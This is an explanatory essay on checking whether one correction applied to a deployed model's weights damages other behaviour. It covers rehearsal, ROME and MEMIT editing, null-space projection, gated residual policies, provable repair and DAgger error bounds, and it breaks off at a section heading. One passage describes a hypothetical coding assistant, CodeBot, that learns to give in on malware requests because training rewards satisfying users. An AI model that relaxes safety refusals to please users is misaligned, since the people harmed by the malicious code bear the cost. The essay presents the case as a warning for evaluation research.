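# Checking that one human correction does not damage a deployed model's other behaviors

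## How one correction becomes a change in the weights

Some AI systems keep learning after release. When a user fixes a wrong answer or a worker guides a robot arm by hand, software converts the correction into an update that changes the numbers determining how the system behaves. The operator wants to repair one fault, but the same numbers produce everything else the system does, so an update can damage unrelated behavior, and the damage may stay hidden until somebody needs that behavior. Researchers call the study of such systems continual learning. Auditing a single update is a narrower problem within it, and the evidence comes from work on language models, robots and ordinary software testing.

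### Two corrections

A user asks a language assistant whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO as the answer. The assistant replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses this exchange to illustrate a method that trains a model on such complaints. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The method scores the assistant's reply twice with the same model, once with the original conversation and once with the complaint added to the prompt. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. The result is negative when the complaint makes a token less probable, as it does for the superfluous tokens in this reply. The update raises or lowers the model's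 token probabilities accordingly, so that next time the model should answer only YES or NO without a complaint in the prompt.

In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulate a delivery task in which a robot carries an object through one of two gaps in a wall. One of their scripted users prefers the low gap. When the robot heads for the high one, this user takes over and controls it until the attempt ends. A correction given while the robot is acting is called an intervention. The system stores it as a series of pairs, each made up of a state (the positions of the robot, object and goal) and the action the user chose in that state. After ten attempts, the system trains the robot's policy, the function that picks an action for each state, to reproduce those actions.

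Both the assistant and the robot's policy are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers, the weights. Pathak and Krishna's policy has about 65,000 weights between its two hidden layers. The largest model that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained has about eight billion. Training also requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output lies from the wanted output. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a small distance the opposite way:

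new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A network with one weight can show the whole process, including what can go wrong. Its output for an input x is w × x, with w = 3. For x = 2 the network outputs 6, and a person corrects this to 4. The loss is the squared error, (6 − 4)² = 4, and its gradient with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 4) × 2 = 8. With a step size of 0.05, the weight falls from 3 to 2.6, and the output for x = 2 improves from 6 to 5.2. The output for x = 10 also drops, from 30 to 26, which is five times the change in the corrected output, even though nobody corrected it. Real networks have enough weights to treat different inputs differently, which reduces this side effect but does not eliminate it, because every input still passes through many of the same weights.

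### Gradient steps and rehearsal

The simplest way to apply a correction is to take gradient steps only on the corrected example. Repeated steps like this can erase earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, reports that the problem was first observed in small experimental networks more than 35 years ago and that it also affects large language models.

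In a recent example, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in the standard way to imitate the assistant replies in about 14,000 logged conversations. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.9 to 73.2, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, fell from 58.1 to 51.2. Training it instead on the users' reactions in the same conversations left the MMLU-Pro score at 58.0. Forgetting probably explains only part of the drop, because some of the imitated replies came from older, weaker models, and learning to copy worse answers lowers a model's performance even if it forgets nothing.

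The usual defense is rehearsal, which mixes earlier training data into the update. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, half of each training batch comes from the current session's corrections, a quarter from earlier sessions' corrections, and a quarter from the demonstrations used to first teach the robot its task. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands under human supervision, also fixes the proportions, but does so to keep the rare human data from being outweighed by the robot's own far more numerous experiences. It draws half of every batch from demonstrations and interventions.

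Rehearsal works, and one of Pathak and Krishna's results shows how persistent its effects can be. They removed a user whose preferred gap all the remaining users disliked, then continued training. The removed user's habit shrank to 15% of its initial size and stayed there, because the system kept training on the old corrections in the store. Once they deleted those corrections, the habit shrank to 2%. Rehearsal therefore protects only behaviors that have examples in the store, and a large language model's original training data is far too big to repeat after each correction. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) addresses this by condensing the data seen so far into a handful of examples, though its tests cover only text classification.

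### Direct edits

Model editing does without ordinary retraining. The editor selects particular weights, works out how they must change for the model to give the new answer, and overwrites them. ROME and MEMIT, two widely studied methods, do this for single facts and for large batches of facts. A newer variant removes the human editor. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model of 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and rewrote the weights behind them without computing any gradient, and it became better at problems it had not seen. (The earlier and better-known *Self-Adapting Language Models* by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) is a different thing: there the model writes its own training examples, and ordinary gradient steps do the rest.)

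In one version of the 2026 experiment, each session tested its edit on a reserved set of practice problems before submitting it, and could withdraw the edit. This is a sensible precaution, but practice problems of the kind the edit is meant to improve would not expose a loss in some other skill. Limiting the edit to a few weights doesn't help much either, because those weights may affect many answers.

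### Add-ons to a frozen network

The main network can also stay unchanged while a small extra network learns the correction. Language models commonly use an adapter for this, usually built with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of new weights on top of the frozen ones. Pathak and Krishna tried a separate adapter for each user of their robot, so that removing a user meant deleting one file. Roboticists more often train a residual policy, whose output is added to the old policy's action to adjust it.

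Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, built a version with a switch. The humanoid robot in their experiments executes the action

a = a_old + g × r

where r is the learned adjustment and g is a gate, either 0 or 1. A person nudged the arm during eight to ten attempts at each task. From these nudges the system learned when to open the gate and which directions of adjustment to explore, and the robot then practiced on its own. Average success on three precision tasks rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. Whenever the gate is closed, the robot performs precisely the old action. During practice the gate was open for 8.5% of the time steps in one task and 21.3% in another.

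This is the strongest protection of old behavior among the methods described so far, but it covers single actions, not whole tasks. After the gate has opened and closed again, the arm may be somewhere the old policy would never have taken it, and the old policy's action there may be a poor one. Singh and colleagues also tested a simpler residual that directly imitated the human nudges through the same gate. On tray stacking it succeeded in 3 of 12 trials, compared with 7 for the unmodified old policy. With so few trials, the difference could be luck. Still, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) similarly reports that residual policies trained on interventions from two standard collection methods struggled to learn the new behavior while keeping the original capabilities. Freezing the network guarantees that the operator can get the old model back by deleting the add-on, but not that the combined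 system still behaves like the old model.

### What deployed systems do in late 2026

Most language products don't change the model's weights when a user corrects them. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe memory features as already widely used and weight changes after deployment as a research topic. A memory feature saves the correction as text in a separate store and adds relevant notes to the prompt in later conversations. Gradient Flow's 2026 commentary *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* explains that memory is preferred because changes to it are cheap and people can inspect and undo them.

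Memory has its own defects. Letta, a company that sells memory software for AI agents, concedes that models do not reliably write notes that remain useful, and that stored memory can degrade over time. A badly worded note can also do harm in conversations it was not meant for. If a user asks for one formal email, and the system saves the note "write formally" and loads it into every conversation, every answer changes even though the weights stay the same. But an auditor can read the note that caused the change.

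It is unclear whether weight updates teach a model faster than notes do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, compared the two using simulated users who wanted an assistant to adopt their habits. When three users trained one shared model, updating the weights took 10.3 sessions on average, and the better of two memory systems took 14.5. When each user had a separate model, the figures were 15.0 and 15.1.

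Products that do change their weights pool many corrections first. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor turns users' reactions into training signals for its Composer model. Each cycle uses billions of tokens of interaction, and a new version can go out every five hours. Even OpenClaw-RL, which serves individual users, collects 16 samples before each training step. Robotics laboratories routinely train on interventions, but their updates also normally draw on many attempts. The methods surveyed in *Pixel-UMI* (2026) include fine-tuning the whole policy, training small add-ons and combining experience from a fleet of robots. Some systems combine text and weights. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that extracts written lessons from a model's deployment,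 then trains them into the weights.

An update that follows a single correction is therefore a limiting case. *OCRR* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn from corrections, tests this case by requiring one update step per correction and forbidding retraining in batches. The case is most likely to arise when there are no other users' corrections to pool, as when a small model adapts to one person on a laptop. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) examines the risk of forgetting in that setting. A single-correction update is also the simplest to audit, because only one human act separates the old model from the updated one, so an auditor who cannot tell what that correction did is unlikely to find a pooled update easier.

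### Which changes count as damage

An update should change more than the corrected answer. If a company appoints a new chief executive and a user corrects the name, the model should also change its answer about who signs the company's annual report, but not its answer about who founded the company. Inputs are in-scope if the correction should change how the model responds to them, and out-of-scope otherwise. A side effect is a change that the update causes in the model's responses to out-of-scope inputs.

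Calling a behavior "unrelated" in this sense is a judgment about what the correction meant. An auditor cannot make that judgment from the weights, where almost everything is related to everything else, and the correction itself is often ambiguous. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to rewrite an email to a teammate in a formal tone. Training on that request penalizes words such as "Hey" and "Just", and they expect the model to write more formally when this user needs help with work emails. Work emails are in scope on any reading, and a birthday message to a friend is surely out of scope. Two reasonable auditors could disagree about a note to a colleague who is also a friend, so the operator has to decide whether such cases are in scope before anyone can count side effects.

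Robot interventions are even harder to interpret. Pathak and Krishna's user takes over because of the wrong gap, then keeps driving until the object is in place. The user also likes the object set down low, so the recorded actions include a low placement that the user did not intend to teach. A robot that later puts objects lower has learned this from the data. The lower placement is a side effect only if the correction is taken to be the complaint about the gap rather than the whole recorded drive.

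Training a model can have side effects that nobody would think to check for. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality and the model began to mention goblins more often. That was deliberate training on a much larger scale than one correction, but it shows that even a careful list of neighboring topics can miss a side effect.

### Evaluations that expire

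Developers and government institutes test models before release, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 7, 2026) argues that these tests are not enough for a model that learns in use. An evaluation examines one fixed set of weights, and its results apply to the released model because that model has the same weights. The first update after release changes the weights, so the results then describe an earlier version of the model.

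The essay's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes a test of whether it refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals, and most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons. If training rewards satisfying users, CodeBot learns to give in more easily, with no attacker involved. Every update changes the same weights that encode its refusals.

CodeBot is invented and the essay contains no measurements, but its central point holds without them, because testing one set of weights does not test another. The evidence on how much behavior changes is milder than the essay's tone. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 user reactions, none of its five main benchmark scores fell. The smaller Qwen3-4B dropped from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding questions while improving elsewhere. An old evaluation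 may therefore remain roughly right for a long time, but it is hard to know whether it has, and none of those five scores measures refusals, which is where CodeBot went wrong.

Repeating the full evaluation after every update would answer the objection. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this the ideal but judge it infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. The remaining option is to examine the update itself and ask what would show, given the old model, the updated model and the correction, that out-of-scope behavior is no worse.

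"No worse" means no worse than the old model, so a fault that was there before does not count against the update, and neither does a new answer that is as good as the old one. Let Q(M, x) be how well a model M handles an input x, averaged over repeated tries because many models answer with some randomness. The damage at x is Q(old, x) − Q(updated, x). An auditor can try to establish that the average damage over out-of-scope inputs is below some small tolerance, or that the damage is below it for every such input. An update that slightly improves a robot's driving almost everywhere but makes it ignore one kind of obstacle satisfies the first claim and badly fails the second. Randomly drawn test cases can support the claim about the average, but the claim about every input needs an argument about which inputs the update can affect, and for most updates that argument has to start from the mathematics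 of the gradient step.

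## What the mathematics of a single update predicts

### Interference between two examples

To a first approximation, the gradient step already determines what a correction does to every other input. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on the corrected example i, and gⱼ the gradient of the loss on some other example j. A step of size η moves the weights by −η gᵢ. If the step is small, the loss on j changes by

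change in loss on j ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The dot product gᵢ · gⱼ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A positive product means the correction also improves example j, and a negative one means it makes j worse, which researchers call interference.

Suppose a model has two weights and is updated with a step size of 0.01. The loss gradient is (3, 4) for the corrected example and (−4, 1) for another example. The correction lowers the corrected example's loss by 0.01 × (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) = 0.25. The dot product of the two gradients is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 1 = −8, so the correction raises the other example's loss by 0.01 × 8 = 0.08.

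Rehearsal works by changing this sum. If the update averages the two gradients, the result is (−0.5, 2.5). The loss then falls by 0.045 on the old example and by 0.085 on the corrected one, but the latter reduction is about two thirds smaller than it would be without rehearsal.

The estimate fails when the gradients change noticeably during the step. In the one-weight network from the previous section, the output for x = 10 dropped from 30 to 26. If 30 was the right answer, the loss at x = 10 and its gradient were both zero before the update, so the estimate predicts no damage. The loss actually rises to (26 − 30)² = 16. The estimate omits the curvature term, ½η² gᵢᵀHⱼgᵢ, where Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on j. In this example, that term equals exactly 16.

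This failure matters because auditors most want to protect the behavior the old model already gets right, where loss gradients are smallest. Estimating the change in the output instead of the loss helps. In the one-weight network, the output at x = 10 has a gradient of 10, so the predicted change is −0.05 × 8 × 10 = −4, which is correct. In a deep network this is again only an approximation, and it gets worse over many steps. The plain dot product also no longer applies with the optimizer Adam, which rescales the step separately for each weight. Even an accurate estimate requires an example j, so an auditor can use it to rank the inputs they already have but not to find ones nobody thought of.

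### Choosing where to write a fact

The effect of a direct edit can be calculated exactly, at least inside one layer. A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward network turns the token's vector into a list of activations, k, and then multiplies it by a matrix W to get its output, v = Wk. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, treats W as a memory. The key k stands for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value v carries what the model associates with that subject.

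They chose a layer using causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and gives "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the subject's tokens, so the model no longer gives that answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its value from the normal run. If the answer comes back, that state carries information the model needs to produce it.

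Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the outputs of ten neighboring feed-forward networks at that token recovered 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore edit a feed-forward matrix in the middle of the model, at layer 18 of 48.

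These are averages, and some facts differ from them. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last one. More important for an audit, causal tracing shows where the model recalls the fact being corrected, but not what else depends on the same matrix.

### The ROME update

ROME needs a key k\* for the subject and a value v\* for the new fact. The key is the average of the activations at the last token of the subject's name, taken over several prompts that put different short random text before the name. With the weights unchanged, gradient descent then finds the value, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.

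It remains to change W so that it returns v\* for k\* and otherwise changes as little as possible. Put the keys already in memory side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. If training fitted W to these pairs as well as possible, W minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖², and so

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should also minimize this error, but under the condition Ŵk\* = v\*. The standard device for such a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, which changes the equation to

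Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Write C for K Kᵀ and subtract the first equation from the second. This leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Rank-One Model Editing takes its name from this.

The side effects follow in one line. Multiplying the update by any other key k shows that the output for k moves by

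p × (v\* − Wk\*), where p = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The bracketed term is the change the editor inserted, and p is the fraction of that change that reaches k. p is 1 for the edited key. The formula depends only on the matrix added, so it holds even if training did not fit W perfectly.

### Who pays for the edit

C records how often the sampled keys point in each direction and how strongly. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If all the sampled keys have length one and lie along the two axes, (1, 0) is four times as common as (0, 1). The edited key, k\* = (1, 1), overlaps equally with both. C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. The common key therefore receives 0.25 / 1.25 = 20% of the inserted change, and the rare key receives 1 / 1.25 = 80%. Without the weighting by C⁻¹, each would receive 50%.

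ROME lowers the average side effect. The sum of the squared fractions, weighted by frequency, falls from 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25 to 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.8, and no other update that inserts the fact makes it smaller. But the largest side effect rises from 50% to 80%, and it occurs on the rare input. In a test that samples inputs at the same frequencies, four fifths of the cases would be the common input, which changed least.

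Which keys count as rare depends on the sample used to estimate C. Nobody has a list of the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys collected while the model reads Wikipedia. If an assistant mostly writes code or speaks a language other than English, its associations would still be protected according to how common their keys are in Wikipedia. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, study the extreme case in image classifiers, where the edited key has a component that no sampled key shares. They conclude that C then cannot properly separate the edit from old associations. In the two-key example, reducing the weight of the rare direction from 1 to 0.01, to imitate a nearly absent key, puts more than 99% of the change on the rare key.

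C does not protect another group of inputs, those whose keys are nearly the same as the edited prompt's. The key depends on the subject's name and the words before it, so a question about when the Space Needle was built can have nearly the same key as a question about where it stands. The fraction is then close to 100% whatever C is, and only the penalty used in finding v\* limits the damage, though imperfectly. After an edit naming Microsoft as the developer of *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL sometimes stopped treating it as a video game.

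Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the fraction p for repeated edits and measured it between pairs of 128 facts in 11 language models. Most values were close to zero, especially in larger models, so the average side effect should be small. But every model also had a tail of pairs with large values. In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 between the names "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky". An edit in that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's to French.

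"Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had a fraction of 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning. Another possible explanation is that the names end in the same characters, and the first layer forms the key from little else. ROME edits a middle layer, where these particular pairs may have more distinct keys, though Hu and colleagues found other overlapping pairs in the later layers too. Either way, a list of topics related to the edit is a poor guide to where p is large. An auditor with access to the weights can compute p directly for millions of stored inputs, which takes much less computation than having the model answer them all.

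This analysis covers only the output of one layer. Later layers may cancel out a large change or turn a small one into a different answer, so an auditor can use p to decide where to look, but not to predict what the model will do.

### When the code differs from the formula

Even when the derivation is correct, a coding error can make an update harmful. Some single ROME edits made a model collapse into repeating one word, and *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced this to the released code, which used the averaged key k\* in some places in the formula and the key of the plain prompt, k₀, in others. The denominator became k\*ᵀC⁻¹k₀, which can come close to zero if the two keys differ. With C = diag(4, 1), k\* = (1, 1) and k₀ = (1, −0.2), the denominator is 0.05 instead of 1.25, which makes the row part of the update 25 times too large. Using the same key throughout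 made the abnormal updates smaller by orders of magnitude, and the sudden collapses stopped.

The size of the update is therefore worth checking first, since the check takes seconds. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) summed the absolute values of the weights in the edited matrix of GPT-2 XL during a long series of edits. The total rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, but by no more than 0.27% in any layer they examined during ordinary fine-tuning. A very large update is a clear warning, but a small one is little evidence of safety, because damage also depends on the update's direction, and the effect of an ordinary-sized edit can carry over almost in full to another key.

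### Spreading edits over layers

MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replace the strict condition Ŵk\* = v\* with a compromise. The new matrix minimizes the squared error on the old pairs plus the squared error on the new ones. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the differences between the wanted and current values, the update is

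Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the estimated key matrix multiplied by λ, a weight (typically 15,000) that sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones.

For a single edit, the compromise makes the update weaker without changing its direction. In the example with C₀ = diag(4, 1), the edited key receives 56% of the intended change, the common key 11% and the rare key 44%. Relative to the change at the edited key, the common and rare keys still receive 20% and 80%, as before. A larger λ therefore reduces side effects only by weakening the correction. The direction changes only when K₁ contains several new keys.

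MEMIT's other innovation is to spread the change across several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that should appear at layer 8, then inserts a sixth of the missing change at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. It recomputes the keys after each layer because editing a lower layer changes the inputs to the higher ones.

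Splitting the edit across six layers should reduce the largest unintended changes. If two subjects have a fraction of 0.95 at one layer and zero at the other five, the unintended change is roughly 0.95 / 6, or 16%, of the intended one. However, the edit now affects pairs that overlap at any of the six layers, so fewer inputs are badly affected but more are slightly affected. The choice of layers also matters. Yang and colleagues repaired an image classifier at one layer after another and got very different results, with no single layer best in every case.

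### Projecting an edit away from what must stay

*AlphaEdit* (2024) aims to keep a layer's output unchanged for a chosen set of old keys. Let K₀ hold those keys, and let W be the layer's weights. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the output for each of those keys stays the same. The directions that achieve this form the null space of K₀. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), a standard decomposition of K₀K₀ᵀ finds the null space and yields a projector P, a matrix that removes everything outside it. The editor then looks for the best update of the form ΔP, with penalties for disturbing earlier edits and for the size of the update.

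In the two-key example, preserving (1, 0) means the update can use only the second direction. If we ignore the penalties, the three methods divide the side effects as follows.

| Update that inserts the new value at (1, 1) | Share reaching the common key (1, 0) | Share reaching the rare key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 50% | 50% |
| ROME's weighting by C⁻¹ | 20% | 80% |
| Projection that preserves (1, 0) | 0% | 100% |

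Unlike ROME, the projection guarantees that the update leaves the edited layer's outputs unchanged, but only for keys in the sample and their linear combinations. The update can still change the outputs for other keys, so the auditor mainly has to check whether the sample covers the behaviors that should be preserved.

A large sample causes a different problem. If its keys span every input dimension of the layer, the exact null space contains only zero. To make any edit, the editor must then treat rarely used directions as unused. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much edits to Llama-3 8B changed the layer's output for keys that should have been unaffected. The change was not zero, it grew as edits accumulated, and it was often larger than MEMIT's, even though MEMIT does not guarantee exact preservation. *BetaEdit* attributes this to the approximate null space. The theorem is still correct,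 but the program does not meet its condition. An auditor can check the condition by multiplying the update by K₀ and seeing whether the result is zero.

### A claimed impossibility

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, contains a theorem that an edit cannot be both perfectly local and perfectly general. The theorem applies to layers that store more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is anything the layer represents by a direction of its own. With n features in d dimensions, the ratio α = n/d is above 1, so the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

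The core of the theorem is right and follows from elementary algebra. A perfectly local update maps every key except the edited one to zero. If those other keys span the space, the update must be the zero matrix, which edits nothing.

In the proof, however, "perfect generalization" requires only that the edited key return its new value, whether or not paraphrases do. The conflict is therefore between locality and making any edit at all, even one that works for only a single wording. The theorem also covers only changes to one matrix that acts on all inputs. It does not apply to a gate that switches an add-on off, like the one on Singh and colleagues' robot, or to a separate memory. Guo accepts the exception for separate memories when explaining why some methods from 2025 handle far more edits than the thesis predicts.

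How much imperfection the theorem requires is a different matter. Guo puts the average disturbance of the other features at no less than

(c/√d) × (1 − 1/α)

of the inserted change. The constant c describes how much the keys overlap. With the thesis's values for Llama-2 7B (d = 4,096, α ≈ 2.1, c ≈ 1.10), the bound is 0.9%. The proof has a gap here, since it assumes that overlaps are at most c/√d and later uses an expression of the same form as a minimum. The scale is still about right for keys spread evenly in all directions, for which an exact least-squares calculation gives a typical disturbance of 1.1%. A change of that size in one layer may not alter a single answer.

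Hu and colleagues found that real keys are not spread evenly. Their measure differs from the overlap in the thesis, but fractions above 0.95 are hard to reconcile with every pair of keys barely overlapping. The danger for an auditor lies in the few pairs that overlap heavily, and a bound on the average does not show how much those pairs overlap.

Guo also derives an "editing budget" of about 13 edits for Llama-2 7B, after which the accumulated disturbance exceeds a tolerance of 0.1. This number is much less reliable. Raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the budget from 6 to 19. The formula also adds the disturbances as if they all pushed in the same direction, but the proof assumes they are independent. Independent disturbances partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of edits, and the same inputs give a budget of about 85.

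The thesis reports good agreement with experiments on ROME, but its figures for MEMIT fit poorly. The predicted budget for MEMIT is 38 edits, but the share of old answers retained had already fallen to 90.4% after 15 edits and 83.7% after 25. The budget would matter little for a single correction. However, the theorem does establish that an auditor of such an edit should not expect zero change and has to decide how much is tolerable.

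### What provable repair can certify

Provable repair changes a network only if there is a proof that the result meets every written requirement. The requirements can cover old behavior as well as new. For example, an operator might require the network to give the corrected answer of 4 for x = 2 and still answer 30 for x = 10.

The one-weight network cannot meet both demands, because the first requires w = 2 and the second requires w = 3. Gradient steps on that weight would therefore have damaged one answer to fix the other. Adding a constant b to the output, so that the network computes wx + b, makes it possible to meet both demands, with w = 3.25 and b = −2.5. The network is now certain to give the two listed answers, but its output at x = 5, an unlisted input, has changed from 15 to 13.75.

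A certificate can also cover a whole region of inputs. The new output differs from the old by 0.25x − 2.5, which is linear, so the largest and smallest differences on any interval are at its ends. At x = 8 and x = 12, the differences are −0.5 and +0.5, so the output changed by at most 0.5 for every input between them. These two calculations bound the change for infinitely many inputs, which no sample of test cases can do.

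Many real networks compute functions made of linear pieces. If a repair changes only the last layer, the boundaries between pieces stay where they are and each requirement becomes a linear inequality in the new weights. A standard solver then either finds weights that satisfy every requirement or proves that none exist. If the requirements hold at the corners of every piece in a region, they hold throughout the region. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and neurons, which limits the method to small networks or thin slices of the input space. Researchers have certified repairs over such slices for networks of about 13,000 weights that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For image classifiers with millions of weights, they have certified repairs only for lists of individual images, which is a much weaker result.

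Cruder bounds exist for large models, but they quickly become useless. Suppose an edit at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL changes that layer's output by at most some small amount for every possible input. If each of the 29 layers above it could at most double a difference, the final output could change by more than 500 million times that amount. The real effect is probably far smaller, but the proof has to allow for the worst case at every layer.

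A certificate requires a region defined in numbers, and nobody can define all questions unrelated to the Space Needle that way, even with faster computers. Exact guarantees for large language models therefore cover either listed inputs or the output of a single layer.

Robots have fewer inputs, and an operator can often define a region of positions and speeds. But a certified limit on the change in each action does not limit where the robot ends up, because each altered action changes the state from which the policy acts next. Theory for this problem usually bounds an average over the states a policy visits, as in the error bound for DAgger, an algorithm that trains a policy on expert corrections of its own attempts.

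## What DAgger and HG-DAgger guarantee and what they measured

### Why copied behavior drifts

DAgger's error bound is easiest to understand by comparison with that of behavioral cloning, an older method that trains a policy to reproduce the actions in a person's recorded demonstrations. Training is ordinary supervised learning, but when the policy is used, each action helps determine the next state. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learns from people driving in the center of the road. If small errors carry the car toward the edge, it reaches states for which nobody recorded an action, and it may not recover.

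Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) observed this in two video games in the paper that introduced DAgger, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In a kart race, a steering policy trained on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and gave no examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so the data contained no examples of standing right next to an obstacle.

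Let T be the number of steps in the task and let each step cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of running a policy π for all T steps, and π\* is the expert. Finally, ε is the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The square appears because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability about ε, and every step after that mistake may add 1 to the total cost. For T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can reach 25, half the largest possible total.

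This is a worst case, but errors compound severely in milder cases too. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. For the same 1% error rate and 50 steps, the formula gives about 9.4 mistakes, compared with 0.5 if the predictions were independent.

The quadratic bound applies when a policy chooses among separate options. In continuous control, such as moving a robot, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). A deviation that grew by 10% at each step would be 117 times as large after 50 steps.

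### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the expert's advice in the states that the learned policy actually reaches.

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The current policy runs the task, mistakes included.
3. For every state reached in that run, the expert gives the action that would have been right.
4. The algorithm adds these labeled states to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
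5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, it tests the policies and returns the best one.

In a common variant, the expert controls the system for a fraction β of the steps during data collection, and β shrinks each round.

In the kart game, each round of DAgger added one lap, about 1,000 labeled states, to the training data. After 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track, while a policy trained with an earlier method still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the policy learned to get unstuck because the training data included states from its own failures, in which it was close to obstacles.

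### What the bound covers

After enough rounds, the sequence of policies contains at least one policy π with

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward, and ε_N is the average error of the single policy that best fits the expert over the states visited in all N rounds. With T = 50, an error of 0.01 and u = 1, the middle term is 0.5, compared with 25 for cloning.

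The comparison favors DAgger in two ways. First, it assumes that mistakes are easy to repair. When even an expert can't undo a mistake, such as a robot dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 25. Second, it uses the same error rate for both methods. Cloning has to match the expert only in the states the expert visits, while ε_N also covers the states that poor early policies reach, where matching the expert may be harder.

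*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that part of the gap comes from the older analysis. If cloning minimizes the logarithmic loss, which penalizes giving the expert's action a low probability, its total error can also grow only in proportion to T. The result requires a network that can represent the expert exactly and an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. For experts who vary, as people do, quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

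### A good policy somewhere in the sequence

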